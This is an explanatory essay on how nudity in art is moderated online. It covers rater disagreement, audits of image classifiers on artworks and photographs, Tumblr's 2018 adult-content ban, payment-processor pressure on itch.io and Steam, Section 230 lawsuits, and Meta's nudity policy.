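### How much raters disagree

Asking more people, and a more varied group of them, might produce better labels. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) did this for AI-generated images in *Whose View of Safety?*. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 pairs of prompts and resulting images, including 300 in the sexually explicit category. At least 20 people rated each pair on a five-point scale for how harmful they found it and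 how harmful they thought others would find it.

The raters disagreed a great deal, partly because the researchers deliberately chose images that had divided an earlier panel. Their agreement score was 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Differences between groups were small. When a woman and a man rated the same image, the probability that the woman gave the higher harm score was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 between Black and white raters and 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters. The gaps narrowed when people estimated what others would find harmful.

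Small differences between groups of raters can still change labels. The researchers simulated a typical safety test by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each panel's scores. For each type of content, women would probably have flagged between 9 and 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. South Asian raters flagged several explicit images that other raters passed, but age made no large difference to how raters scored explicit content. Ethnicity mattered most for images involving stereotypes.

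These results concern harm, not whether something is pornography, and the images weren't chosen as art. Still, they suggest that a panel with the right mix of ages and genders would capture only part of the disagreement. Moral values, which Kim Awa's research linked to people's judgements of painted nudes, might account for more of it. Rastogi and colleagues propose studying raters' values next.

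### What a majority vote erases

Suppose a company wants labels for 1,000 charcoal drawings of nudes. A fifth of its raters have taken life-drawing classes and consider all the drawings acceptable, while the rest consider them all explicit. The company sends each drawing to five randomly chosen raters and keeps the majority's answer.

A drawing is labeled "acceptable" only if at least three of its five raters have taken the classes. The chance of that is about 5.8%, so of 1,000 drawings, roughly 58 are labeled acceptable and 942 explicit, even though a fifth of all the votes were for "acceptable". The 58 differ from the rest only in which raters they happened to get, so a classifier trained on these labels will probably label all such drawings explicit.

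Hiring more raters makes this worse. With 25 raters per drawing, the expected number of drawings labeled acceptable falls below one. Majority voting works well when raters are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, because the mistakes cancel out. Here no rater made a mistake, but the procedure discarded the life-drawing students' answer as an error even though they gave it a thousand times.

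Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022) that keeps each rater's answers separate and trains a model to predict how each individual would label something new. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance twelve people of whom six have taken life-drawing classes. The software draws simulated jurors to match, predicts their votes and combines them. It repeats this with many juries so the result doesn't depend on one draw. In a test on toxic online comments, the juries that practitioners composed changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

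A jury with seven life-drawing students among its twelve members would reverse every label on the charcoal drawings. With only two, it would reverse none, but the developer would see the ten-to-two vote. The method doesn't determine who should be on the jury, but its advantage is that somebody has to choose the members openly. With a majority vote, the makeup of the group depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

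Simulated jurors also have to resemble the people they represent. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small language model to rate their images from the viewpoint of particular demographic groups. The correlation with those groups' real ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Jury learning should do better because it learns from each person's own answers, but it needs those answers. Yahoo and Bumble haven't released their raters' answers. No individual raters labeled the images that Kim's scripts collected or those that LAION found with CLIP.

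## Three nudity classifiers tested on artworks

In 2024, Riccio and colleagues published a test of three public nudity classifiers on more than 3,300 artworks. The classifiers were NudeNet, Bumble's Private Detector and OpenNSFW2, the newer version of Yahoo's model. The researchers collected all three by September 2023, so the results apply to that generation of image classifiers, not to the vision-language models that Meta and others have tested since.

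Their smallest image set contained 143 contemporary artworks with nudity, all censored by online platforms between 2016 and 2023. Almost 80 artists had sent the images to Don't Delete Art, a campaign run by free-expression groups and artists. Instagram had censored 80 of the works and Facebook 22, and the platform is unknown for 53. A few works were censored on more than one platform. About two-thirds of the set were photographs or photorealistic drawings. The researchers also took 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, nearly half of them made between 1900 and 1950, and 3,043 pornographic images from 15 subreddits. They chose recent Reddit posts because the classifiers were unlikely to have trained on them.

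The table gives the share of each set that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Classifier | Censored artworks | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues counted every artwork as safe, so the two art columns show false positive rates. The pornography column shows recall. OpenNSFW2 did worst on art, flagging nearly half of the censored works and more than a third of the WikiArt nudes.

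Private Detector had the fewest false positives, but it missed about 850 pornographic images, compared with about 130 for NudeNet. Subtracting the share of art flagged from the share of pornography flagged is more informative than counting false positives alone, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have none. For the censored works, the difference is 61 percentage points for NudeNet, 51 for Private Detector and 47 for OpenNSFW2. Private Detector was therefore worse than NudeNet at distinguishing censored art from pornography, and had fewer false positives because it flagged less of both. A stricter comparison would be to raise NudeNet's threshold until it caught only 72% of the pornography, as Private Detector did, and then count the artworks it still flagged.

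Bumble's reported accuracy of 98% can be consistent with a recall of 72%, because Bumble measured accuracy on its own labels. The lewd pictures that people send in dating chats also probably differ from those they post in pornography forums.

The classifiers often disagreed about individual works. All three flagged only 5 of the 143 censored works and all three passed 55, so the outcome for the other 83 would depend on which classifier a platform used. Riccio and colleagues found the unanimously flagged works no more explicit than the unanimously passed ones, but noticed that the flagged works tended to show a body near the centre with little around it. Five works are weak evidence of a pattern, because three classifiers flagging independently at these rates would agree on about five by chance. On WikiArt, all three flagged 81 works, including Lucian Freud's *Naked woman on a sofa*, compared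 with about 7 expected by chance, so the classifiers do seem to have learned something in common about painted nudes.

### Gender, period and artist

Two of the classifiers flagged female nudes on WikiArt more often than male ones. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of works showing women and 5.5% of works showing men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Both differences were statistically significant.

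OpenNSFW2 didn't show this gap. It flagged 35.0% of the female nudes and 35.7% of the male ones, and for works from 1800 to 1850 it flagged 45.5% of the female nudes and 55.7% of the male ones. The labels from Yahoo's editors don't seem to have made the model more likely to flag a painted woman than a painted man. If NudeNet did learn from Yahoo's labels, its gap probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the images its makers added later.

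Of the 81 works that all three classifiers flagged, 75 show at least one woman. WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, and around 65 would be expected even without bias, so the count is not strong evidence of bias.

The classifiers generally flagged older works more often. OpenNSFW2 flagged about half of the female nudes from before 1800 but only a fifth of those made since 2000. One plausible reason is that painters before 1900 mostly tried to make flesh look real, while many later ones distorted or simplified the body. A resemblance to photographs would also help explain why the classifiers flagged the censored contemporary works, which are mostly photographic, more often than WikiArt's paintings. Riccio and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they suggest another possibility, that some of the famous paintings were in the classifiers' training data.

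Zinaida Serebriakova, a painter born in the Russian Empire in 1884 who later worked in Paris, made 53 of the WikiArt nudes. All three classifiers flagged the same 11 of them, compared with the one or two expected at the average rate. They all flagged only 3 of the 54 works by Amedeo Modigliani. A living artist who painted nudes like Serebriakova's could have about a fifth of them removed, even on a platform that acted only when all three classifiers agreed.

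Riccio and colleagues conclude that certain artistic styles are more likely to be censored. They may be right, since Serebriakova painted lifelike bodies and Modigliani stretched and flattened his. But she also often painted one woman lying down and filling much of the picture, so the classifiers may have reacted to the pose. Comparing reclining nudes by several painters would help separate the effects of style and pose.

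### Retraining on more paintings

Riccio and colleagues tried to improve the classifiers by showing them more art. They fine-tuned the classifiers, which means they continued training the existing networks on a smaller set of examples. They set aside 145 WikiArt nudes and 145 pornographic images for testing and trained on the rest, excluding all 143 censored works from training. They adjusted only the last layer of NudeNet and OpenNSFW2, but continued the normal training for Private Detector.

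On the test images from WikiArt and Reddit, all three classifiers then scored above 95%. They did much worse on the censored works:

| Classifier | Censored works judged safe before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 57.9% |

All three classifiers ended up near 60%. Private Detector lost over 20 points because training made it stricter. It caught about three-quarters of the pornographic test images before training and nearly all of them afterward.

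Riccio and colleagues infer that an image alone may not contain enough information to distinguish these artworks from pornography, but the choice of training images suggests a simpler explanation. The safe examples came from an online collection of mostly painted art, while the unsafe ones were pornography from Reddit, presumably almost all photographs. A network could classify most of these correctly by learning to tell a painting from a photograph, which would be no help, or even harmful, on a set in which two-thirds of the works are photographs or look like them. The networks must have learned more than that, or they would have flagged about 67% of the censored works instead of 40%. Still, researchers should fine-tune a classifier on fine-art nude photographs labelled safe before concluding that the image alone isn't enough.

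### Comparing pictures with words

The researchers got better results with CLIP and their ten phrases for art and pornography. This method passed 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes. It caught 82.8% of the pornography, more than Private Detector but 13 percentage points less than NudeNet.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 artworks like the censored ones and 1,000 pornographic images. NudeNet would wrongly flag 347 artworks and miss 42 pornographic images, while CLIP would wrongly flag 153 and miss 172. Switching to CLIP would spare 194 artworks but let through 130 more pornographic images. Many people would accept that trade, but far fewer would if the platform received 10,000 pornographic images, because switching would then let through 1,300 more of them to spare the same 194 artworks.

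None of the pornographic images that CLIP missed showed sexual intercourse. Most showed women in what Riccio and colleagues describe as refined poses and lighting. CLIP was apparently more likely to classify a photograph as art if it looked polished, so it might flag an artist's deliberately harsh pictures more often than a professional pornographer's work.

This complicates one of the researchers' proposals, to ask art experts for further concepts to compare with each image, such as pose and lighting, because those qualities seem to have misled CLIP. Experts might still find phrases that distinguish the images better, but someone would need to test them on new images. Riccio and colleagues compared different numbers of their own phrases on the same three image sets, so other collections could give worse results.

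### How far the figures reach

The range of 21.5% to 47.9% comes from works that platforms had already censored and that artists then chose to submit to a campaign, so it does not measure the share of nude art that platforms remove. If the platforms' software resembles the public classifiers, the set contains an unusually high share of the pictures that such software gets wrong. The rates for nude art in general would then be lower, perhaps closer to the 7.4% to 35.8% found on WikiArt, although WikiArt's famous paintings are not typical of what artists post either. With only 143 works, each percentage also has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, and probably more because some artists contributed several works.

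Oddly, there were also 55 works that platforms had censored but none of the classifiers flagged. Riccio and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have improved over the years, or that platforms may use stricter models or have other reasons for restricting nudity. The platforms' written rules may explain many of these cases. Meta's art exception does not cover nude photographs, so Instagram may have followed its own rule when it removed some of the photographs in this set. Flagging those photographs still counts as an error in the test.

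That verdict depends on the assumption that all artistic nudity is safe. Riccio and colleagues based this assumption on the typical contrasts that Maes discusses, and acknowledged exceptions. Riccio's doctoral thesis, *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls it "a simplification of a complex issue". If a classifier labelled one of Schiele's most explicit drawings as pornography, the result would count as a false positive in this test, even though the label would be correct on Maes's account. The pornographic set has the opposite problem, because the researchers counted every picture from a pornography forum as unsafe.

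NudeNet flagged 34.7% of the censored works, correctly or not. Comparing this with how people would sort the same images would help us judge how bad it is, and Riccio and colleagues recommend doing so. Human moderators might also mistake many of the photographs for pornography, in which case replacing the software with people would help less than artists hope.

Nobody outside the platforms can check how closely the public classifiers match the private ones, though Riccio and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the technology is similar. There is some direct evidence about commercial services that companies rent out. Artnome (2018) reported that the artist Tom White had run such services on 20,000 prints in the collection of New York's Museum of Modern Art and on abstract prints he had designed to trigger them. Google's and Amazon's software rated White's *Mustard Dream* as more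 objectionable than all 20,000 of the museum's prints. *Tobacco Rose*, a pin-up by the pop artist Mel Ramos, ranked second. Commercial classifiers could therefore also react strongly to patterns in which people see no body, but because White designed *Mustard Dream* to provoke them, the result doesn't show how often they misjudge ordinary art. A Guardian investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that commercial image services rated pictures of women as more "racy" than pictures of men.

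### Ordinary photographs of women and men

Leu and colleagues studied that difference between women and men on a much larger scale. They used no art, only photographs of people that they took to be safe, so they did not have to decide whether a nude is pornographic. They tested three other classifiers: the five-category classifier trained on images from Reddit forums, LAION's detector and the safety checker for Stable Diffusion.

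Leu and colleagues took about 11,000 photographs from each of two research collections in which earlier researchers had noted whether the people shown appeared to be women or men. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) contains captioned images collected automatically from the web, and MSCOCO contains photographs labelled for the objects in them. Leu and colleagues counted every image as safe, so the figures below are all false positive rates.

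| Classifier | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The largest gap between women and men, 17.9 percentage points, is for LAION's detector on GCC. It flagged nearly one in five pictures of women and fewer than one in a hundred pictures of men. The same detector made only one mistake on a separate collection of 11,685 images without people.

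Leu and colleagues found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed harmless activities such as playing sports, eating or posing for a camera. Some of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity. The researchers then covered random parts of the images and measured how the detector's score changed. The score depended mostly on faces. In one picture, the detector responded to a woman's face even though the man beside her had much more skin exposed. The safety checker's false positives included pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

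The gap of 17.9 points may exaggerate how differently the detector treats women and men in comparable pictures. Web images of women may be more suggestive on average than those of men, and Leu and colleagues say that GCC's loose collection method may have let in more pictures that resemble explicit ones. The gap was much smaller in MSCOCO, at 4.3 points, but the detector still flagged women more than six times as often as men.

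The audit also found higher false positive rates for people with lighter skin, although they outnumbered people with darker skin in the collections by about eight to one. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of pictures of people who appeared to be 15 to 29 years old, compared with 3.5% for those who appeared to be 30 to 64.

Leu and colleagues didn't measure false negatives because they lacked a reliable collection of explicit images and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping one. Their audit therefore can't show whether the five-category classifier had low error rates because it is accurate or merely because it is lenient. Riccio and colleagues could tell that Private Detector was lenient only because they had also tested it on pornography.

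### Newer models and the opposite assumption

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of newer models on a large collection of nude art. Riccio's thesis repeats the results for the same three classifiers. It is therefore unclear whether the software that platforms use in December 2026 still flags a third of such works.

*Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) revisits the question about women and men, using the same GCC photographs as Leu and colleagues to compare older classifiers with vision-language models that explain their decisions. Two of the models tested were stricter on pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. Models that wrote out their reasoning weren't consistently less biased. Users can therefore no longer assume that the bias runs against women, and would have to check each model.

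Other tests do include art but count explicit artworks as unsafe. *UnsafeBench* labels images by their content and intention, regardless of style. Its researchers found that classifiers often missed AI-generated nudity in an artistic style, which they counted as a failure. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe when presented as art. Three of the researchers labelled the images, with an agreement score of 0.47, which they describe as moderate.

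*UnsafeBench* also tested the effect of style directly. The researchers took photographs that classifiers had correctly flagged as sexual or violent and used Stable Diffusion to make them look increasingly like oil paintings. They discarded versions in which the content had changed, which left 17 original photographs and their variations. NudeNet, LAION's detector and a third classifier, Q16, generally flagged fewer images as the painted effect grew stronger. This supports the idea that a picture scores higher when it looks like a photograph, although the sample is very small.

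Because of these two assumptions, Riccio and colleagues would count it as a success if a classifier allowed an explicit oil painting, while *UnsafeBench* would count it as a miss. *KidsNanny* (2026) compared NudeNet with several newer classifiers on 1,054 images from *UnsafeBench*'s sexual category. A high score on those images doesn't show that a newer classifier is better for artists, and might partly reflect a tendency to flag explicit art.

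The same images can also be labelled differently under different policies. Before testing its classifier ShieldGemma 2 on *UnsafeBench*, Google relabelled the images for sexual content, violence and self-harm according to its own policies. Far fewer images then counted as unsafe, according to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). Google reported a score of 64.2% for sexual content on a measure that combines precision and recall, while *KidsNanny* obtained 76.7% for the same model. *KidsNanny* suggests that differences in threshold, instructions or choice of images may explain the gap. Google's relabelling probably contributed too.

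Flagging every nude on WikiArt could be correct on Bluesky, because the "nudity" label, as Majumdar and colleagues defined it for their models, explicitly includes art. The label can lead to a warning instead of a removal, so an artist may mind it less.

Some researchers who test image generators have looked for something better than the old classifiers. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared NudeNet and other detectors with human labels and chose a model that answers written questions about a picture. It found that people and software sometimes disagreed because they interpreted abstract or artistic content differently. *ASCG* (November 2026) still describes NudeNet as a default tool for this purpose and warns that such detectors can mistake swimwear for harmful content.

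## Tumblr's ban on adult content and pressure from outside the platform

Tests of classifiers use a fixed definition of "unsafe," but platforms change theirs, sometimes under pressure from another company. The blogging platform Tumblr had long allowed more nudity than Facebook or Instagram, but it banned most nudity in December 2018.

### From the App Store to the ban

In November 2018, Apple removed Tumblr's app from the App Store. Fortune (2018) reported that some Tumblr users had posted and downloaded photographs of child sexual abuse. On 19 November, Tumblr told users about its "zero tolerance policy" for such material. On 3 December, while the app was still missing from the store, Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, announced a ban on adult content that would start on 17 December.

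In the announcement, Tumblr said the change came from months of thought about its role in its users' community. *On Tumblr, Adult Content is Banned* (Boyd, 2018) quotes D'Onofrio's hope that more people would feel comfortable expressing themselves there, and his remark that the internet has plenty of other sites for adult content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought Tumblr was reacting to Apple.

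The timing supports EFF, but it isn't clear that Apple asked for a ban this broad. The reported problem was images of child abuse, which are illegal and which Tumblr said it didn't tolerate. But a platform that allows nudity has to tell nude photographs of adults from those of minors, and some of its mistakes will be terrible. If it bans both, a wrong guess about someone's age matters much less. Tumblr may have reasoned this way without any instruction from Apple.

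Advertising could also have played a part. Tumblr belonged to the telecoms company Verizon, which had acquired it with Yahoo. According to The Conversation, Katrin Tiidenberg, who has studied self-expression on Tumblr, speculated that the ban had more to do with selling advertisements than with protecting users. Advertisers can influence a platform's rules without proposing them. If they refuse to pay for space near nude pictures, the platform's staff can write a rule to win them back.

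### "Female-presenting nipples"

According to the help page definition quoted by GCN, an Irish LGBTQ+ magazine, Tumblr banned photos, videos and GIFs showing "real life human genitals or female-presenting nipples", and any content, including illustrations, that depicted sex acts. It still allowed female-presenting nipples in connection with breastfeeding, birth or health, for example after a mastectomy or gender confirmation surgery. It also allowed written erotica, nudity in political or newsworthy speech, and "nudity found in art, such as sculptures and illustrations", as quoted by iClarified.

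Under this rule, an ordinary nude oil painting could stay up, and so could a nude drawn on a tablet, which Meta's present policy forbids. Hokusai's print of the fisherwoman and the octopus probably couldn't, because the ban on depicting sex acts covered illustrations. Art photographers had the least protection, since their pictures show real bodies and Tumblr's examples of art didn't include photographs.

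According to Boyd, the art exception did not cover images "so photorealistic" that people could mistake them for real humans, so a very realistic painting of a nude could be banned. The Fader's *Tumblr announces total ban on adult content* (2018) listed "nude classical statues" among the permitted material, which is narrower than the help page's "sculptures" and leaves it unclear whether a modern bronze nude was allowed.

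The phrase "female-presenting" was even harder for software to enforce. The rule may forbid one photograph and permit another of a nearly identical chest because the two people present their gender differently. A classifier can only guess at that from the face, hair or body shape. The health exception may apply if the person has had surgery, but the surgery may not be visible in the picture. Greene (2018), in *Tumblr’s ‘female-presenting nipples’ language isn’t semantic*, called the wording oppression. Even people who accept the distinction have reason to doubt that a classifier can apply it consistently.

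### The mistakes and the people who left

When software flagged a post as adult, Tumblr hid it from everyone except its author and notified the author by email. EFF's *What Tumblr's Ban on 'Adult Content' Actually Did* described the filter as technology "that doesn't work". The best available count of its mistakes comes from a later legal settlement, which mentions around 3,000 successful appeals against takedowns, where Tumblr accepted that the posts should have stayed up.

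Calculating an error rate from that figure would also require the number of posts flagged, and the figure leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. Someone who has already moved to another site has little reason to contest a decision about an old drawing. It also excludes cases where the mistake was in the rule itself, because an art photographer whose nude plainly broke the new rule had no grounds for appeal.

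Many LGBTQ+ people had used Tumblr to share pornography, but also to find one another and express themselves in ways they couldn't elsewhere. EFF argued that the ban pushed marginalized people out of places where they had built communities. Dazed reported that the ban also harmed people who made adult content by suppressing their work excessively. An artist who left Tumblr for Facebook or Instagram would have found stricter rules.

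*The demise of #NSFW* analysed 238 Tumblr posts about the ban and found that users opposed the rule itself and also disputed the owners' right to govern the platform. The users had a point, since they had made Tumblr what it was and had no vote on the change. But the owners may not have felt free to choose either, because their app was missing from Apple's store.

### New York's settlement

New York City's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, began investigating soon after Tumblr announced the ban. Its officials claimed the ban had disproportionately affected LGBTQ+ users. According to Engadget's *Tumblr will review its moderation algorithms after a porn ban-related settlement*, Tumblr agreed in 2022 to hire an expert to look for bias in its moderation algorithms, train its moderators in diversity and inclusion, and revise its appeals process. It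 also agreed to re-examine the roughly 3,000 successful appeals for signs of bias.

These terms dealt with how Tumblr applied its rule and left it free to keep banning nudity. They also came too late for the expert to examine the system that prompted the complaint, because Automattic, the company behind the blogging software WordPress, had bought Tumblr from Verizon in 2019 and said it had since replaced the algorithm. The old appeals were better evidence of what had happened in 2018, although they came only from people who had appealed and won.

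Still, the commission, a public body, had obtained a review that Tumblr's users couldn't have carried out themselves. It did so by treating the classifier's errors as possible discrimination, without having to decide whether any particular picture was art.

### Apple again, and the return of nudity

Tumblr also had trouble with the App Store under its new owner. In December 2021, it restricted what people could see in its iPhone app. Users who tried to open a blog flagged as explicit got a message instead, and some saw fewer suggested posts. In an explanation reproduced by iClarified, Tumblr said it had to make changes to comply better with Apple's policies on sensitive content and "remain in Apple's App Store". The same blogs could remain accessible through a web browser.

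In *Tumblr vs. the App Store*, a collection of comments on the episode, the technology writer John Gruber accepts that Apple will be overzealous about pornography to protect its brand, but he finds it indefensible that Apple couldn't tell developers what the rules were. Developers who don't know the rules have to guess, and if they guess cautiously, they remove more than Apple wants removed. By mid-January 2022, Tumblr had added a setting that let users choose whether to see sensitive material in the app.

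In September 2022, Tumblr introduced community labels, which let users mark their own posts as containing sexual content, violence or addiction. Other users can then hide, blur or show such posts. Dazed reported that Tumblr changed its rules to allow nudity again as of 31 October, and that the company said it now welcomed a broader range of "expression, creativity, and art". Matt Mullenweg, the head of Automattic, had already warned on his blog, ma.tt, that the labels didn't mean a return to unrestricted adult content.

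Tumblr allowed nudity again almost four years after its 2018 ban, giving artists back much of what they had lost. This suggests that the ban was stricter than necessary, since Apple still ran the App Store when nudity returned. But Tumblr first had to build labels and filters, which takes longer than announcing a ban.

### Payment companies and the games removals of 2025

A shop that sells adult works needs a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set standards for processors and banks, and processors also apply their own policies to shops. If the processor drops the shop, every seller there loses income, including those who sell no adult works.

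Itch.io, a marketplace where independent developers publish games, comics and other works, was vulnerable to pressure through payment companies. In April 2025, it banned a game called *No Mercy* that had briefly been on the site. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, then targeted itch.io and the larger games shop Steam. According to 404 Media, the group published an open letter on 11 July urging PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop processing payments on platforms that host "rape, incest and child sexual abuse-themed games".

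The campaigners thought nobody should make money from games about sexual violence, and payment companies take a share of each sale. Those companies can also act faster than legislators in dozens of countries. 404 Media asked co-signatories of the letter whether they had checked its accusations, but got no reply.

On 15 July, Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" and blamed restrictions from payment processors and financial institutions. On 23 July, itch.io removed all works marked NSFW from its search and browse pages. Buyers kept what they had bought, but other users could no longer find the works. According to Checkpoint Gaming's *Itch.io delists all “adult” games to keep its payment processors happy* (2025), the change affected thousands of games, and developers waited hours for an explanation.

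Itch.io gave its reasons in *Update on NSFW content* (2025). Steam's staff approve every product page before it goes on sale, so they could pick out particular games. Itch.io lets anyone publish, and it didn't trust the tags on its more than two million pages. It was also a small company with "limited ability to 'push back'", and without PayPal it couldn't have paid many of its creators.

Hiding everything marked NSFW would penalize creators who had tagged their works accurately and miss any mislabeled adult works. Itch.io also hid free works, which earned payment companies nothing. It began restoring the free works about a week later, as GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reported, but planned to restore paid works much more slowly. Meanwhile, it suspended Stripe payments for adult content and looked for other processors.

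Itch.io's written policy had always required sellers to follow the acceptable use policies of the payment processors linked to their accounts, so other companies wrote part of its standard and could change it. Itch.io admitted that this was vague and added a list of themes that card networks prohibit, but conceded that many items on the list "can be argued either way".

In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard said that it hadn't evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. It did require shops to have controls to prevent unlawful purchases, "including illegal adult content".

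Mastercard and itch.io could both be telling the truth. Itch.io said it was waiting for decisions from Stripe and PayPal, and Mastercard's standards can affect a shop that Mastercard never contacts. A processor that risks trouble with a card network has a reason to be stricter than the network, and a shop that risks losing its processor has a reason to be stricter still. A developer whose lawful game is removed as a result would struggle to find anyone who admits to making the decision. Whether campaigners and payment companies should have this power is a separate question, but a system in which nobody takes responsibility for the rule is hard to defend.

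### American liability law

Lawsuits can put similar pressure on platforms. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 has generally protected platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, leaving the users responsible. Platforms can also remove posts without much legal risk, because courts generally treat moderation as the platform's own protected speech. In 2018, Congress narrowed Section 230's protection with a law known as FOSTA, which made it easier to sue websites that promote or facilitate prostitution. EFF counts liability law among the pressures behind Tumblr's ban, which came later that year.

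In two cases that juries decided in March 2026, plaintiffs got around Section 230 by objecting to features such as autoplay, recommendations and endless scrolling instead of to particular posts. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing platforms that harm young people, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety and enabled child sexual exploitation, and ordered it to pay $375 million.

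Shapiro (2026), in *Meta and YouTube’s recent losses in youth social media addiction cases*, explains that some artists worry the verdicts could weaken the protection that makes platforms willing to host their work. These artists depend on the platforms to publish it and to help strangers discover it. The fear rests partly on an argument by Mike Masnick in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). Masnick thinks nobody would become addicted to an Instagram that had the same autoplay, notifications and recommendations but showed only drying paint, so the harm must come from the content.

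If this is right, a company that fears another verdict has a reason to remove risky content. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nude drawing earns a platform one cent from advertising and has a one in 100 million chance of contributing to a $6 million award. The expected cost is six cents, so the company saves money by deleting the drawing, even though it would almost certainly have hurt nobody. The artist usually can't sue over the deletion, so removing the drawing carries little legal risk. The same incentive exists whenever the law punishes platforms for leaving harmful content up but not for taking harmless content down.

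Masnick's argument is weaker than it seems. A faulty brake harms nobody while the car is parked, but the manufacturer is still responsible when someone drives it. Similarly, addiction could require both interesting videos and a design that keeps children watching them. Meta made a version of Masnick's argument in court, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to its platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

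Supporters of the verdicts consider them overdue. One campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said the verdicts had ended the technology companies' "free rein to addict and harm children". Shapiro also reports the complaint that Section 230 has let companies avoid lawsuits that would have forced them to hand over internal documents. Such documents might benefit artists too, since they could show how a company designs the recommendation systems that hide or promote artists' work.

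Supporters can also answer the artists directly. If the design is what a company is liable for, it can reduce its risk by changing the design and leave the drawings alone. The next ruling in New Mexico mostly fits that answer. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta was a public nuisance, as Moon (2026) reported in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, describe measures that include:

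- a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18
- mandatory warnings on the platforms
- hiding the number of likes on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise
- stopping adults from messaging children with whom they have no connection
- better tools for estimating users' ages

None of these requires Meta to delete an artwork. Biedscheid also left autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendations alone, because restricting them only for Meta would favour its competitors. This disappointed the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who thinks these features contribute to adolescents' mental health problems. It should reassure artists who rely on recommendations to find an audience. The age checks could affect these artists more, because Meta shows many nude paintings only to adults and would hide them from any adult its software misclassifies as a teenager.

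The order applies only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. Meta has also appealed the Los Angeles verdict, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported in July that YouTube had too. On 10 August, a federal appeals court let some 2,400 similar lawsuits proceed. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits Over User Addiction Claims* (2026), the judges said the companies had appealed too early, so the court didn't rule on whether Section 230 covers platform design. About 3,300 more cases were pending in California's state courts.

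Meta has since settled some of the largest claims. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the company would pay 47 states and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that Meta also settled with an 18-year-old woman from Mississippi during jury selection at the end of October, while her case against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, continued. Settlements leave the question about Section 230 open, and no appeals court appears to have answered it yet. For now, Meta's lawyers have to advise the people who write its rules without knowing which posts could cost the company money.

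## Meta's nudity rule and images of Himba women

Meta updated its nudity policy more than 13 times in five years, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, last updated in June 2023. It has tightened the policy at least twice since then.

### What the policy allowed in November 2026

The main ban covers photographs and digital images that show an adult's genitals or anus, a close-up of bare buttocks, or a female nipple. Male nipples are fine. Meta makes several exceptions and attaches different conditions to them:

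| What the picture shows | What Meta does |
|---|---|
| Female nipples during breastfeeding or a protest | Allows it, with no label or age limit listed |
| Nudity in a health context, such as childbirth or a mastectomy | Adds a warning label |
| Nudity in the context of gender confirmation surgery | Adds a label and shows it only to adults |
| Nudity in the context of famine, genocide or war crimes | Adds a label and shows it only to adults |
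| "Real-world art" that focuses on nudity | Adds a label and shows it only to adults |
| "Real-world art" that depicts sexual activity | Shows it only to adults |

Somewhat oddly, Meta's policy gives a painted nude an age limit and a label, while a painting of a couple having sex seems to need only the age limit. Hokusai's print of the fisherwoman and the octopus falls under two conflicting clauses. One bans art depicting a fetish that involves bestiality. The other lets adults see art depicting bestiality if the people and animals aren't real and the user shares it neutrally or to condemn it. A reviewer would have to decide whether the print depicts a fetish, but the policy doesn't define the term.

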